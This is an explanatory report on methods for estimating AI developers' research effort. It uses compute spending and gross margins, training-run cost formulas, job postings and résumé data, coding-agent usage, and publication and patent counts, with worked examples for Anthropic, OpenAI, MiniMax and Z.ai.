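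Contracts with cloud companies also complicate the estimate. Until 2026 OpenAI booked 20% of the revenue from Microsoft products that ran on its models, but had no compute costs for them because Microsoft paid for the chips. Anthropic pays for the chips when cloud companies sell its Claude models, books all the revenue, and gives the companies a cut. Epoch AI cites a report that this cut was $360 million in 2025. If Anthropic had already deducted it when calculating the 40% margin, customers used $2.34 billion of compute instead of $2.7 billion, and the research share rises from 60% to 66%.

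Analysts can estimate customer computing from usage instead of revenue. If a company processes 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day and each chip handles 2,000 tokens a second, customers occupy about 58,000 chips around the clock. At 500 tokens a second, they occupy about 231,000. The true speed depends on the model's size and on how many requests a chip handles at once, and companies seldom publish either. They also keep spare chips for busy hours. Usage is therefore better for checking an estimate than for producing one.

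### Anthropic's research share in 2026

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, gave outsiders firmer numbers. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the $8.945 billion compute bill for the first half of the year went to R&D, and an estimated less than a third went to serving customers.

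A second figure from the prospectus, the 85% margin that Palazzolo highlights in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, allows a closer estimate. If this is the gross margin for the same six months, serving customers cost 15% of the $16.286 billion of revenue that EconoTimes reports, or $2.44 billion. That is 27% of the compute bill, which fits "less than a third" and leaves up to 73% for research.

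The true share could be somewhat higher, because the cost of serving customers includes more than computing and the chips may account for less than $2.44 billion. It could also be somewhat lower, because some of the remaining compute may be neither research nor paid service. For example, if Anthropic books the cost of answering non-paying users somewhere other than the cost of revenue, that compute is part of the 73%. About 70% is a reasonable estimate from the two reports.

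Before the filing, outsiders had put the margin far lower. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, inferred a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter from data on compute. That margin is inconsistent with the compute expense Anthropic later filed. Second-quarter revenue was $11.555 billion, which Sacra puts at 2.08 times compute and infrastructure expense, so that expense was about $5.6 billion. At a 44% margin, serving customers would have cost $6.5 billion, which exceeds the total and would make research compute negative.

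If computing is the only large cost of serving customers, Anthropic's margin in that quarter was at least 52%, even if it did no research. An analyst can calculate this minimum from revenue and the compute bill alone. Treating the whole bill as the cost of serving customers is a mistake. For the first half of 2026, it gives a margin of 45%, which is close to PitchBook's figure and about half of what Anthropic reported.

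The method also becomes more sensitive to errors in the margin as revenue grows relative to compute spending. In 2025 Anthropic's revenue was 0.66 times its compute spending, so an error of ten percentage points in the margin would shift the estimated research share by about seven points. In the first half of 2026 revenue was 1.82 times compute spending, and the same error would shift the share by 18 points.

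A research share of 73% means Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion on research compute in six months, compared with $4.1 billion in all of 2025, so the yearly rate more than tripled. The rise in the share, from 60% to 73%, is less certain. The 2025 figure comes from press reports, and a jump in margin from 40% to 85% is so large that the two margin figures may not cover the same costs.

### OpenAI's research share fell as its research grew

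OpenAI's share moved in the opposite direction. Epoch AI estimated the company's 2024 compute spending from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shared with investors that September. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years, meaning that only part of its cost was counted in each year. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period, which implied that OpenAI spent $2 billion on this item in 2024. Including training, research compute then came to $5 billion, or 74% of the $6.8 billion total.

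Epoch AI also used this $6.8 billion as the 2024 cloud bill in its estimate of OpenAI's chips, so the two-year guess probably affects that estimate too. The guess changes the amount of research compute much more than its share. If OpenAI had spread the cost over four years, research compute would have been $7 billion and its share 80%. If the $1 billion was the full amount for the year, they would have been $4 billion and 69%.

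The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI checked them against revenue of about $3.7 billion. Inference spending of $1.8 billion implies a margin of about 50%, which is plausible for a company losing a lot of money on research.

In 2025 OpenAI's compute bill rose to $16.3 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that research and inference each took about half. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites a projection of about $9 billion for research compute, slightly over half. Research compute therefore grew by 60–80%, but its share of the total fell by about 20 percentage points because the cost of serving customers roughly quadrupled. Applying the 2024 share to the 2025 bill would have given an estimate of $12 billion for research compute, too high by a third or more.

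### From a training run to its cost

The second method starts with released models. Developers or outside researchers can often estimate how many arithmetic operations a training run took, and Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, convert this number into dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

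Chip speed is the theoretical maximum in operations per second, utilisation is the share of that maximum the run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

A run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations on Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, takes about 5.6 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation. An H800 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so at that utilisation it completes about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ in an hour. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $11 million.

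Denain and Wu assume that utilisation is between 15% and 35% for most training and that a chip-hour costs between $1.50 and $3.00. These ranges put the cost of the example run between $6 million and $28 million. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is harder to price. The chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which keeps them less busy. The study gives two ranges for utilisation in this kind of training, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. At 5%, the example run would cost $56 million.

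Chip speed also has to match the precision of the arithmetic. The speed above is for 16-bit numbers. The H100e unit is based on the 8-bit speed, which is twice as high, so using that speed in the formula for a 16-bit run would halve the estimated cost. Among the models in the study, only MiniMax-M2 used 8-bit arithmetic in training.

To combine the uncertainties, Denain and Wu recalculated the total 50,000 times with randomly chosen inputs. Each time, they used one utilisation and one price for all of a company's models, reasoning that both depend mostly on market conditions. This prevents an overestimate for one model from cancelling an underestimate for another, so the final range is wider and probably more realistic.

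### Final runs as a share of research compute

Adding up final runs gives only part of research compute. To find out how large a part, an analyst needs companies for which both numbers are available. Epoch AI has found three:

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending counted | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Model releases counted | April 2024 to March 2025 | 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
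| Research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final runs as a share of it | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| Research compute per dollar of final runs | $10.40 | $4.40 | $8.10 |

The rest went to experiments, data generation and models that the companies never released. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that experiments cost so much partly because researchers often cannot tell whether an idea works at large scale without using a lot of compute to test it.

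The estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute depends mostly on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI did not know how many operations this run took, so it estimated the cost by multiplying the number of chips by the duration and the hourly price. It assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, basing the chip count partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. Values in the middle of these ranges give about $390 million, most of the $480 million total for final runs. The highest values give $1.2 billion, which is still under a quarter of OpenAI's research compute. The claim that final runs were a minority is therefore much better supported than the 9.6% figure.

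The estimate also depends on the spending period chosen. A company pays for a model's development months before releasing it, so Denain and Wu compared spending with the models released one quarter later. One quarter is a rough rule, and small timing errors have large effects because spending grows so quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that growth rate, moving the spending period by one quarter changes the amount by about 40%. Z.ai's spending was growing even faster. About $183 million of its $216 million fell in the second half of the period, so ending the period six months earlier would have removed most of the spending.

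Denain and Wu's estimate of MiniMax's research compute may be too low. They give $141 million for a full year that includes the first nine months of 2025, but Epoch AI's spending breakdown gives $142 million for those nine months alone. If the nine-month figure is right, final runs took less than 22.6% of the yearly total.

A larger uncertainty comes from Hailuo 02, MiniMax's video model, whose training compute is unknown. Denain and Wu estimated its cost at $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. They considered the estimate reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of the company's revenue, and companies tend to spend more on training the models that matter most to their business. No other model affects MiniMax's total nearly as much. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share from 22.6% to 12.2%, close to the other two companies' shares.

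That correction is too large, because it removes Hailuo's final runs but keeps its experiments in the research total. If Hailuo accounted for the same fraction of research compute as of revenue, the share for MiniMax's other models would be about 18%. Z.ai's share is probably too high, since its research compute includes only fees paid to outside providers, not research on hardware it owns.

All three percentages are shares of spending, and shares of computation would differ. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers debug. If OpenAI's final runs had twice the utilisation of its other research, they accounted for 9.6% of the spending but about 18% of the operations. An analyst comparing research compute with a legal threshold measured in operations would need the share of operations.

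Denain and Wu also tested whether companies behind the leaders spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy ideas that others have already tested. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. The test covers only three companies and has wide margins of error, so it is weak evidence either way.

### Why GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI was spending more on research than before.

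A model first learns from a huge body of text in pre-training, and then developers teach it to follow instructions and solve problems in post-training. Most developers once used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI gives the example of a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to make post-training far more productive, so that tripling it improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training. In Epoch AI's example, tripling post-training would cost an extra $4 million, compared with $400 million for pre-training.

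Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer match the old performance with about a tenth of the pre-training, which lowers the illustrative cost from $202 million to $22 million. But the methods needed a lot of testing and new training data, and each test was slower and more expensive on a larger model. OpenAI was also under pressure because Anthropic's models were better at coding than its own. Epoch AI thinks this is why OpenAI chose a smaller model and applied the new methods to it as far as its time and compute allowed.

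GPT-5 probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5, including experiments. OpenAI's research effort rose by more than half in 2025, but an analyst who assumed that research compute moves in proportion to the largest final training run would have concluded that it fell.

Epoch AI did not expect the saving to last. By one estimate, developers were increasing this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, which would raise spending from $2 million to $200 million in eight months. After that, scaling up post-training would cost as much as scaling up pre-training once did. In September 2025 Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

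### What a published training cost reveals

A company spent at least as much on research as its released model cost to make, unless someone else paid for the computing. It also had enough chips to finish the training run. The example run of 5.6 million chip-hours would have needed about 2,600 chips for 90 days. Adding the costs of several released models gives a higher minimum estimate, provided the analyst counts a shared base model only once.

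Scaling up from the minimum is much less reliable. If the example run was a company's only final run in the period, the shares in the table imply research compute of $50 million to $117 million. Uncertainty about utilisation and price widens this to $27 million to $293 million. The wider range combines the extreme values at every step, so it is wider than a 90% interval, but it still assumes that the company resembles one of only three examples.

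A cheap model is also weak evidence of a small research programme. Epoch AI notes that many claims exaggerate how little the Chinese company DeepSeek spent on its R1 model. A developer may have tested hundreds of ideas before a short final run, or used a larger, unreleased model to generate training data for a smaller one. In the second case, Epoch AI says it is unclear whether the smaller model's training compute should include the compute used to train the larger one.

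Developers can also learn from their rivals' models. Anthropic said that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. MiniMax's training costs do not include the computing that produced Claude's answers. Anthropic paid for that computing, and an estimate based on subtraction would count it as customer use, although it served another company's research.

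## Counting researchers from hiring data and job postings

Research effort also includes labour, and few AI companies publish how many researchers they employ. Outsiders estimate the number from job advertisements, which show whom a company wants to hire, and online résumés such as LinkedIn profiles, which show who already works there.

### From advertisements to AI jobs

Much of the economic research on AI hiring in the United States uses data from Burning Glass Technologies, which collects job ads from about 40,000 company websites and job boards. The same vacancy often appears on several boards, so Burning Glass uses software to remove duplicates. The company then extracts the employer, location, occupation and required skills from each ad.

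*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2022) compared job advertisements with the official survey of US vacancies. The two totals moved closely together from 2010 to 2018, except for a dip in the advertisements between 2015 and 2017. Technical and professional jobs are overrepresented in the advertisements, but this matters less for measuring AI research than for measuring the whole economy.

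The next step is to decide which advertisements are for AI jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues used a fixed list of 33 skills, ranging from "machine learning" and "speech recognition" to particular software packages. Anyone can check such a list, but it goes out of date quickly. This one contains neither reinforcement learning nor large language models, so an advertisement mentioning only those would not count. The economists also tried a broader definition that included data science, but relied mainly on the narrow one because the broad one could pick up ordinary IT work.

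Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, let the data produce the list. They started with 180 million US advertisements and four core terms: artificial intelligence, machine learning, natural language processing and computer vision. For each of about 15,000 skills, they calculated

AI-relatedness = advertisements that require the skill and also mention a core term ÷ all advertisements that require the skill

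TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning, scores 0.9, and Microsoft Office scores 0.003. An advertisement's score is the average score of the skills it lists, and the advertisement counts as an AI job if its score is above 0.1. A job that requires TensorFlow, data modelling (0.04) and quantitative analysis (0.03) scores 0.32 and counts. A job that requires TensorFlow and nine skills that score the same as Microsoft Office scores 0.09, which falls below the threshold. The method can therefore miss AI jobs that list many skills, although the study's main results held with thresholds of 0.05 and 0.15.

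About 35% of the advertisements don't name the employer, mostly because recruiting sites conceal it. Those advertisements count towards national totals but can't be used to estimate one company's hiring.

### What the studies found

To find out which workplaces hire AI staff, Acemoglu and colleagues scored more than a million workplaces on how much of their work AI could plausibly do, based on the jobs each one advertised in 2010–2012. By 2016–2018, AI job advertisements had grown about 16% more at workplaces that scored one standard deviation higher, which is roughly the difference between finance and mining. The figure fell to 9% when they compared only workplaces in the same industry and adjusted for company size and location. Higher-scoring workplaces also cut their other hiring, but the researchers found no effect on employment or wages across whole industries or occupations.

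Babina and colleagues studied what happens to companies that hire AI staff, using a main sample of 1,993 listed US companies. A company whose share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more between 2010 and 2018 saw about 20% more growth in sales, 18% in employment and 22% in market value. The growth appeared two to three years after the hiring. To test whether the hiring caused the growth, they looked at companies that had long recruited from universities that turned out to be strong in AI. Those companies could hire AI graduates more easily, and they also grew faster.

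Companies that raised their share of AI workers also tended to raise their R&D spending, but the correlation was weak (0.27 after controlling for industry). A change in a company's AI staff is therefore a poor guide to the size of the change in its research budget.

Both studies leave the information and professional services sectors out of their main analysis because the economists were interested in companies that use AI rather than those that develop it. That excludes the kind of company whose research is hardest to see. Babina and colleagues found similar growth effects in the excluded sectors, but neither study checked its counts against a known number of researchers at an AI developer.

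### Advertisements compared with actual staff

Companies may not fill the jobs they advertise, so Babina and colleagues used résumés to count people already in post. They took about 535 million résumés from Cognism, a company that sells contact data to sales teams. These covered about 64% of the US workforce in 2018. They searched the résumés for the 67 most AI-related skills from the job postings, and counted a person as an AI worker in a given year if one of these terms appeared in the job title or description, or in a patent, publication or award from about that time.

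The two sources rank companies in a broadly similar order. For the number of AI jobs, the rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) rose from 0.32 in 2010 to 0.57 in 2018. After adjusting for company size, industry and location, it fell from 0.83 to 0.67 over the same period. Job postings may therefore not have become a better guide, even though the unadjusted correlation rose.

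In 2018, AI jobs made up 0.8% of listed companies' job advertisements but only 0.29% of their employees. Some of this gap is expected, because advertisements reflect new hiring, and a fast-growing occupation makes up a larger share of new hires than of existing staff. But an analyst who used the advertisement share to estimate the staff share would have overstated it almost threefold.

Advertisements also miss people who join a company through an acquisition. Résumé data include them, because Cognism's records move the employees of an acquired company to the buyer. But people update their résumés late, so Babina and colleagues used nothing after 2018, though their Cognism data dated from July 2021. Someone studying an AI company today can't discard more than two years of data, so their count will miss new employees who haven't updated their profiles and include former ones who haven't removed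 the job.

### Who counts as an AI worker

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) built PARAT, the best-known public tracker of companies' AI staff. It covered hundreds of companies and also counted their AI publications and patents. Its workforce figures came from LinkedIn profiles processed by Revelio Labs, a workforce data company that sorts jobs into 1,000 roles. *Private-Sector AI Indicators*, the tracker's documentation from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), sets out two definitions.

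"Tech Team 1" includes everyone with a reasonable chance of working with AI. It covers 111 technical roles, such as software engineers, IT project managers and data centre operators, and 26 less technical roles if the person has a technical degree. "AI workers" is a subset of people in data science or technical research. They must have a degree in computer science, computer engineering or electrical engineering if the job requires an undergraduate degree, or an AI-related PhD if it requires a PhD.

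Neither definition isolates AI researchers. The broad one includes staff who maintain a company's email. The narrow one includes data scientists who forecast sales, but excludes a leading AI researcher with a physics PhD if the job requires that degree. The data also combine most large subsidiaries with their parents, so Google DeepMind can't be counted separately from the rest of Google. They include only one staff count per company, so they can't be used to measure growth. ETO last updated the workforce data in late 2024 and closed the tracker in May 2026.

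The definition of an AI job can greatly change the count. CSET's *China's AI Workforce* classified over 2 million of 6.8 million Chinese job advertisements, more than 30%, as AI jobs. CSET's *Summary of Assessing China's AI Workforce* used 58,228 AI-related advertisements to study the narrower question of where such jobs cluster. A reader who saw only one of these numbers could draw the wrong conclusion about China's AI workforce. CSET has since proposed counting only "AI development jobs", meaning roles that contribute directly to building AI systems, as distinct from jobs that are only related to AI work.

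Job titles alone are not enough to identify researchers. OpenAI, for example, advertised for a "Research Engineer" to make AI models run on a consumer device it is developing. A search for "research" would count that job, although the work is closer to product development.

### Changes of direction

Hiring data are better evidence of a company's direction, and of when it changed, than of how many researchers it has. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the jobs AI developers were advertising in early March 2026 and found a sharp shift towards sales.

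| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related roles, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related roles, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| of which technical staff who help customers adopt AI | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

About 70% of Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to research, which suggests that the last row does not reflect a retreat from research. A company with fast-growing revenue needs many salespeople and can increase its research mainly by buying more computing power. The share of research advertisements measures hiring priorities, and it can fall while research effort rises.

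Advertisements for work that is new to a company are more informative. Denain and Hutcheson found 15 openings for work on OpenAI's consumer device, including one for an engineer to build the imaging system of a portable, battery-powered product. Another 21 were for work on OpenAI's own chips, and seven were for work on robots. Anthropic, which was not developing chips, advertised for people to oversee data centres that other companies build. Such openings can reveal a new project long before its costs appear in any accounts. They are less useful for tracking existing projects, because the same advertisement could be for maintaining a feature or building a new one.

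Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) applied the same approach to six Chinese companies in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* and compared some of the results with reported revenue. Z.ai's commercial openings were mostly for selling to businesses, while MiniMax's were mostly for marketing. This fits their accounts, in which 73.7% of Z.ai's revenue in 2025 came from running models on customers' own hardware and about 70% of MiniMax's came from consumer products. MiniMax was also hiring in San Francisco, London, Dubai and other foreign cities, and earned 73% of its revenue abroad, compared with 9.8% for Z.ai. The revenue figures were already public, so the match shows that job postings reflect real strategy but not that they predict it.

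The same study shows that job advertisements reveal little about amounts. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, advertised for an engineer who could speed up its models with Nvidia's programming tools, and in another advertisement preferred candidates with experience of Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend. ByteDance evidently uses Nvidia chips and is exploring alternatives, but Wu and colleagues could not say how many chips of either kind it has.

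### Where the counts go wrong

An advertisement may lead to one hire, ten hires or none, as Denain and Hutcheson point out. For OpenAI, the 21 chip roles were 3% of all openings, which implies about 700 openings in total and about 50 in research. Those 50 could add 50 researchers at one hire each, or 500 at ten. Even an exact count of hires would not give the change in staff, because it leaves out departures.

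Job postings may miss the most sought-after researchers, because companies approach them directly or buy the start-ups they work for. Babina and colleagues cite industry estimates that acquisitions make up about 10% of companies' AI investment. Omitting these researchers has little effect on a headcount but can have a large effect on a spending estimate, because pay varies so much.

AI jobs advertised on Maimai, a Chinese professional network, typically paid 47,000 to 78,000 yuan a month, or about $79,000 to $130,000 a year, according to TechNode's *Data showed AI job postings surge 29-fold* (2025). Prominent AI researchers earn millions, and one paid $8 million a year costs a hundred times as much as someone at the lower end of Maimai's range. If a company with 1,000 researchers paid an average of $300,000 a year hires ten stars at $10 million each, its headcount grows by 1% but its research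 payroll grows by a third.

Headcount also doesn't measure experience. In the job advertisements that Wu and colleagues examined, US companies required an average of 5.5 years of previous work and Chinese companies 1.6. The study counted the many Chinese jobs with no stated requirement as zero. Among jobs that stated a figure, the averages were 5.5 years for US companies and 3.4 for Chinese companies.

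Job postings can also miss contractors. Training a model takes large amounts of data that people have labelled or written. SpaceXAI had 27 openings for this work in March 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no dedicated openings, although all AI developers rely on such labour. Denain and Hutcheson think the others mostly outsource it or keep the hiring less visible. A comparison of job postings would therefore count this work at SpaceXAI but miss it at its rivals.

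Coverage also varies by country. China and Russia block LinkedIn, so ETO warned users to treat workforce figures for companies outside the US with extreme caution. For Chinese developers, analysts depend more on the press. Caixin Global's *China's AI Hiring Boom Belies a Struggling Job Market* (2026) gives total headcounts, including salespeople and administrators, of about 300 at Moonshot, more than 400 at MiniMax and more than 1,000 at Z.ai. Wu and colleagues' sample contained only 47 DeepSeek job advertisements, too few to divide into meaningful categories.

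Growth in AI hiring differs widely between Chinese recruitment platforms. On Boss Zhipin, a large recruitment site, the average monthly number of new AI advertisements grew by 36.5% in 2024 and 74.1% in 2025, according to Caixin Global, which made it about 2.4 times as high in 2025 as in 2023. TechNode reports that Maimai had 29 times as many new AI openings in July 2025 as in January 2024. Comparing two single months exaggerates growth if the first was unusually quiet, but that can hardly explain so large a difference. The platforms probably classify jobs differently, and AI companies may also have moved their advertising to Maimai.

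### Two counts of OpenAI's staff

Even a company's total headcount, which should be easier to estimate than its number of researchers, is uncertain. Market-research firms such as LeadIQ and RocketReach sell headcount estimates, and journalists report figures from company sources. For OpenAI, the two agreed until the end of 2023, after which press figures were about half those of the market-research firms. For Anthropic, press figures were also lower, but the gap was narrowing.

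Nobody outside the firms that estimate headcounts knows why their numbers are higher than the press figures, because the firms don't publish their methods. If they rely on online profiles, they may include contractors, former employees and people who falsely list a famous employer. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has cautioned against the higher numbers. The press figures are therefore the better starting point, though journalists' sources may leave out some groups of staff.

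An error of this size also distorts estimates of growth. Press figures implied that OpenAI's staff was growing about 1.7 times a year, or doubling about every 16 months. An analyst who used a press figure for one year and a market-research figure for the next would calculate growth of about 3.4 times, twice the true rate. Using the same source for both years avoids this mistake, even if that source's level is wrong.

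### Agents as research labour

Even a perfect count of employees would miss the work that AI agents do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported on October 5, 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about once a month. Epoch AI measured use at API prices, which outside developers pay for the same models. Its fitted growth curves allow the rate to change at certain dates, so the monthly doubling describes only the latest period. A year of growth at that rate would multiply usage about 4,000 times.

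The underlying data come from the company's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means any member of the research organisation, including project managers and people who maintain its computers.

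The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart as showing median daily spending close to zero in February, about $50 in April and $150 in June. Spending then stayed level into July before climbing to about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a company's agent labour can quadruple in weeks without any new hires or job postings.

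Converting these figures into an equivalent number of researchers is difficult. API prices include a profit margin, so the computing costs OpenAI less than $600. The cost per agent also varies widely. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes Peter Steinberger, an engineer at OpenAI who ran 100 coding agents for a month but would count as one person in a headcount. The agents cost about $13,000 each, but could have cost about $3,000 each with cheaper settings.

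Agent time is also hard to convert into human research time, because agents still need supervision. If an agent-hour were worth a human hour, OpenAI's 3.1 agent-days per human day would mean that its research labour had roughly quadrupled. But OpenAI found that, in the six months to July, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was a minimal part of what the agents produced.

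Even capable agents can't all work at once on steps that depend on one another. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell argues that models of technological growth wrongly assume that research can be divided among any number of workers. If he is right, each additional agent adds less than the one before, and adding human and agent hours together overstates the increase in effort. Agent use is best reported separately from headcount, and its cost is already included in research compute.

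An analyst who knew only a company's total agent use would also have to estimate how much of it was for research, just as with its chips. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* found that Codex, the company's coding agent, had become the main AI tool in every department, including legal, finance and recruiting.

OpenAI chose to publish these numbers, and outsiders have few ways to obtain them independently. One is to examine code that a company develops in public. Epoch AI analysed the work of 41 main contributors to the public code of Codex, using language models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which a contributor delivered work had an estimated total of more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier.

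Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something simpler. The method works only on public code, and AI companies keep most of their research code private.

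## Reading publications and patents

Companies also deliberately disclose some of their research in papers and patents. Both list names and dates, so they are easy to count. The counts are a poor measure of an AI company's research effort, but the documents often contain details that help estimate it.

### What papers contain

Authors usually list their employer, so an analyst can collect the names of a company's researchers and notice when they change jobs or topics. The names also give a minimum for the size of the research staff. Ecologists estimate animal populations by catching animals twice and counting how many they catch both times, and an analyst can do the same calculation with authors. If 300 of a company's employees publish in one year, 300 in the next and 200 in both, the estimate is 300 × 300 ÷ 200 = 450 researchers. This assumes that everyone is equally likely to publish, but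 people on secret projects are less likely to, so the estimate leaves most of them out.

Many authors also name their hardware. In 2024, for example, Apple disclosed that it had trained its language models on Google's chips. Some authors add the number of chips and the length of each run. Suppose a paper reports 40 training runs, each on 256 H100s for five days. That comes to 1.2 million chip-hours, or 140 H100s running for a year. The company evidently had at least 256 H100s, which is useful to know about a start-up but not about a leading developer. A company with 600,000 H100e for research could produce a hundred such papers a year with about 2% of its research compute. Authors seldom report failed runs, so a compute total calculated from papers is only a minimum.

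The topics of a company's papers can show a change in its research direction. According to ETO's *OpenAI*, a page of the PARAT tracker, the number of robotics papers from OpenAI fell by an average of 50% a year between 2020 and 2023, while the number on large language models grew by about 3% a year. OpenAI closed its robotics team during this period, so the fall reflected a real change. The slow growth in language model papers was misleading, because OpenAI was putting far more effort into language models by 2023 than in 2020. PARAT found only 18 robotics papers and 40 on language models over a decade, so a few papers more or less would change both growth rates considerably.

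### How much companies publish

In December 2024, ETO's *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker* (PARAT) listed 11,213 AI papers over ten years for Alphabet, Google's parent company, the most of 691 companies. Microsoft had 10,706 and Meta 3,032. ETO found 166 for OpenAI, which ranked 70th, and nine for Anthropic, which ranked 262nd.

PARAT's counting method explains part of this gap. According to ETO's documentation, software links papers in a database of scholarly literature to companies through the authors' stated employers. A paper with authors from two companies counts once for each. Anthropic publishes much of its research on its own website, where such a database can easily miss it. The data also run months or years behind, which affects young companies most. A count also gives every paper equal weight, although OpenAI's AI papers average 1,326 citations each, the highest figure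 in PARAT.

Company participation in the main AI conferences has declined from a peak around 2020, as a share of all papers. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* and two other studies measured this in different ways:

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) | Share of empirical papers with a company author, at five conferences | Peak between 2018 and 2021, then a notable fall by 2024 |
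| *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) | Share of papers with company funding | Down 14% since 2020 |
| *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) | Share that company and university researchers wrote together | Rise until 2020 or 2021, then a fall |

Companies can publish more papers at a conference even as their share of its papers falls. If the conference doubled in size while their share fell by 14%, they would be publishing 72% more papers there than before. Even if they publish fewer papers, they may not be doing less research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* suggests that large companies may be moving to their own publication channels. The papers that companies still submit have become more useful to analysts in one way. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* found that company papers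 now document experiments more fully than academic papers do, the reverse of the pattern earlier in the decade.

### Tighter rules at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the aim was to protect the company's edge in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now needed several approvals, and certain papers had to wait six months, according to Investing.com's summary of the report, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

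Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also reports motives other than competition. According to the researchers, DeepMind held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. An outsider who noticed that DeepMind had stopped publishing model comparisons could easily conclude that it had a secret project, when the reason was embarrassment or caution about a rival.

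Companies can use a result for much longer than six months before they publish it. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models write and improve algorithms. It had produced a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google had already used the rule for more than a year, and said the rule recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. An estimate based on publications would have dated this work at least a year too late.

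### What patents measure

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention for a limited time, in return for a public description of it. *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (Griliches, 1990) reviewed decades of attempts to use patents as a proxy for research. Across companies, R&D spending and patent counts were closely related, with a median R² (the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for) of about 0.9. For the same company over time, the median was only about 0.3.

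Griliches's explanation for the weaker result is that companies tend to patent early in a project but spend most of the money later, on development. A company's R&D budget can therefore rise or fall a lot without much change in its patents. This makes patents least useful for estimating how fast one company's research effort is growing, which forecasters often want to know.

Griliches' simplest model shows what an analyst has to assume in order to work backwards from patents to research:

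K = R + u

P = aK + v = aR + au + v

R is research spending, K is the valuable new knowledge it produces, and P is the number of patents. The term u covers luck and differences in efficiency, v covers everything else that affects patenting, and a is the number of patents per unit of knowledge. Dividing P by a gives R only if u and v are close to zero and a is the same for every company, but AI companies differ greatly in how readily they patent.

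Even when R² is high, an estimate for one company can be far off. If companies typically differed tenfold in their patent counts and R&D spending explained 90% of the variation on a logarithmic scale, the typical error for a single company would still be about a factor of two. Small companies also receive more patents per dollar of R&D than large ones, so using one conversion factor for all companies would overstate small companies' research.

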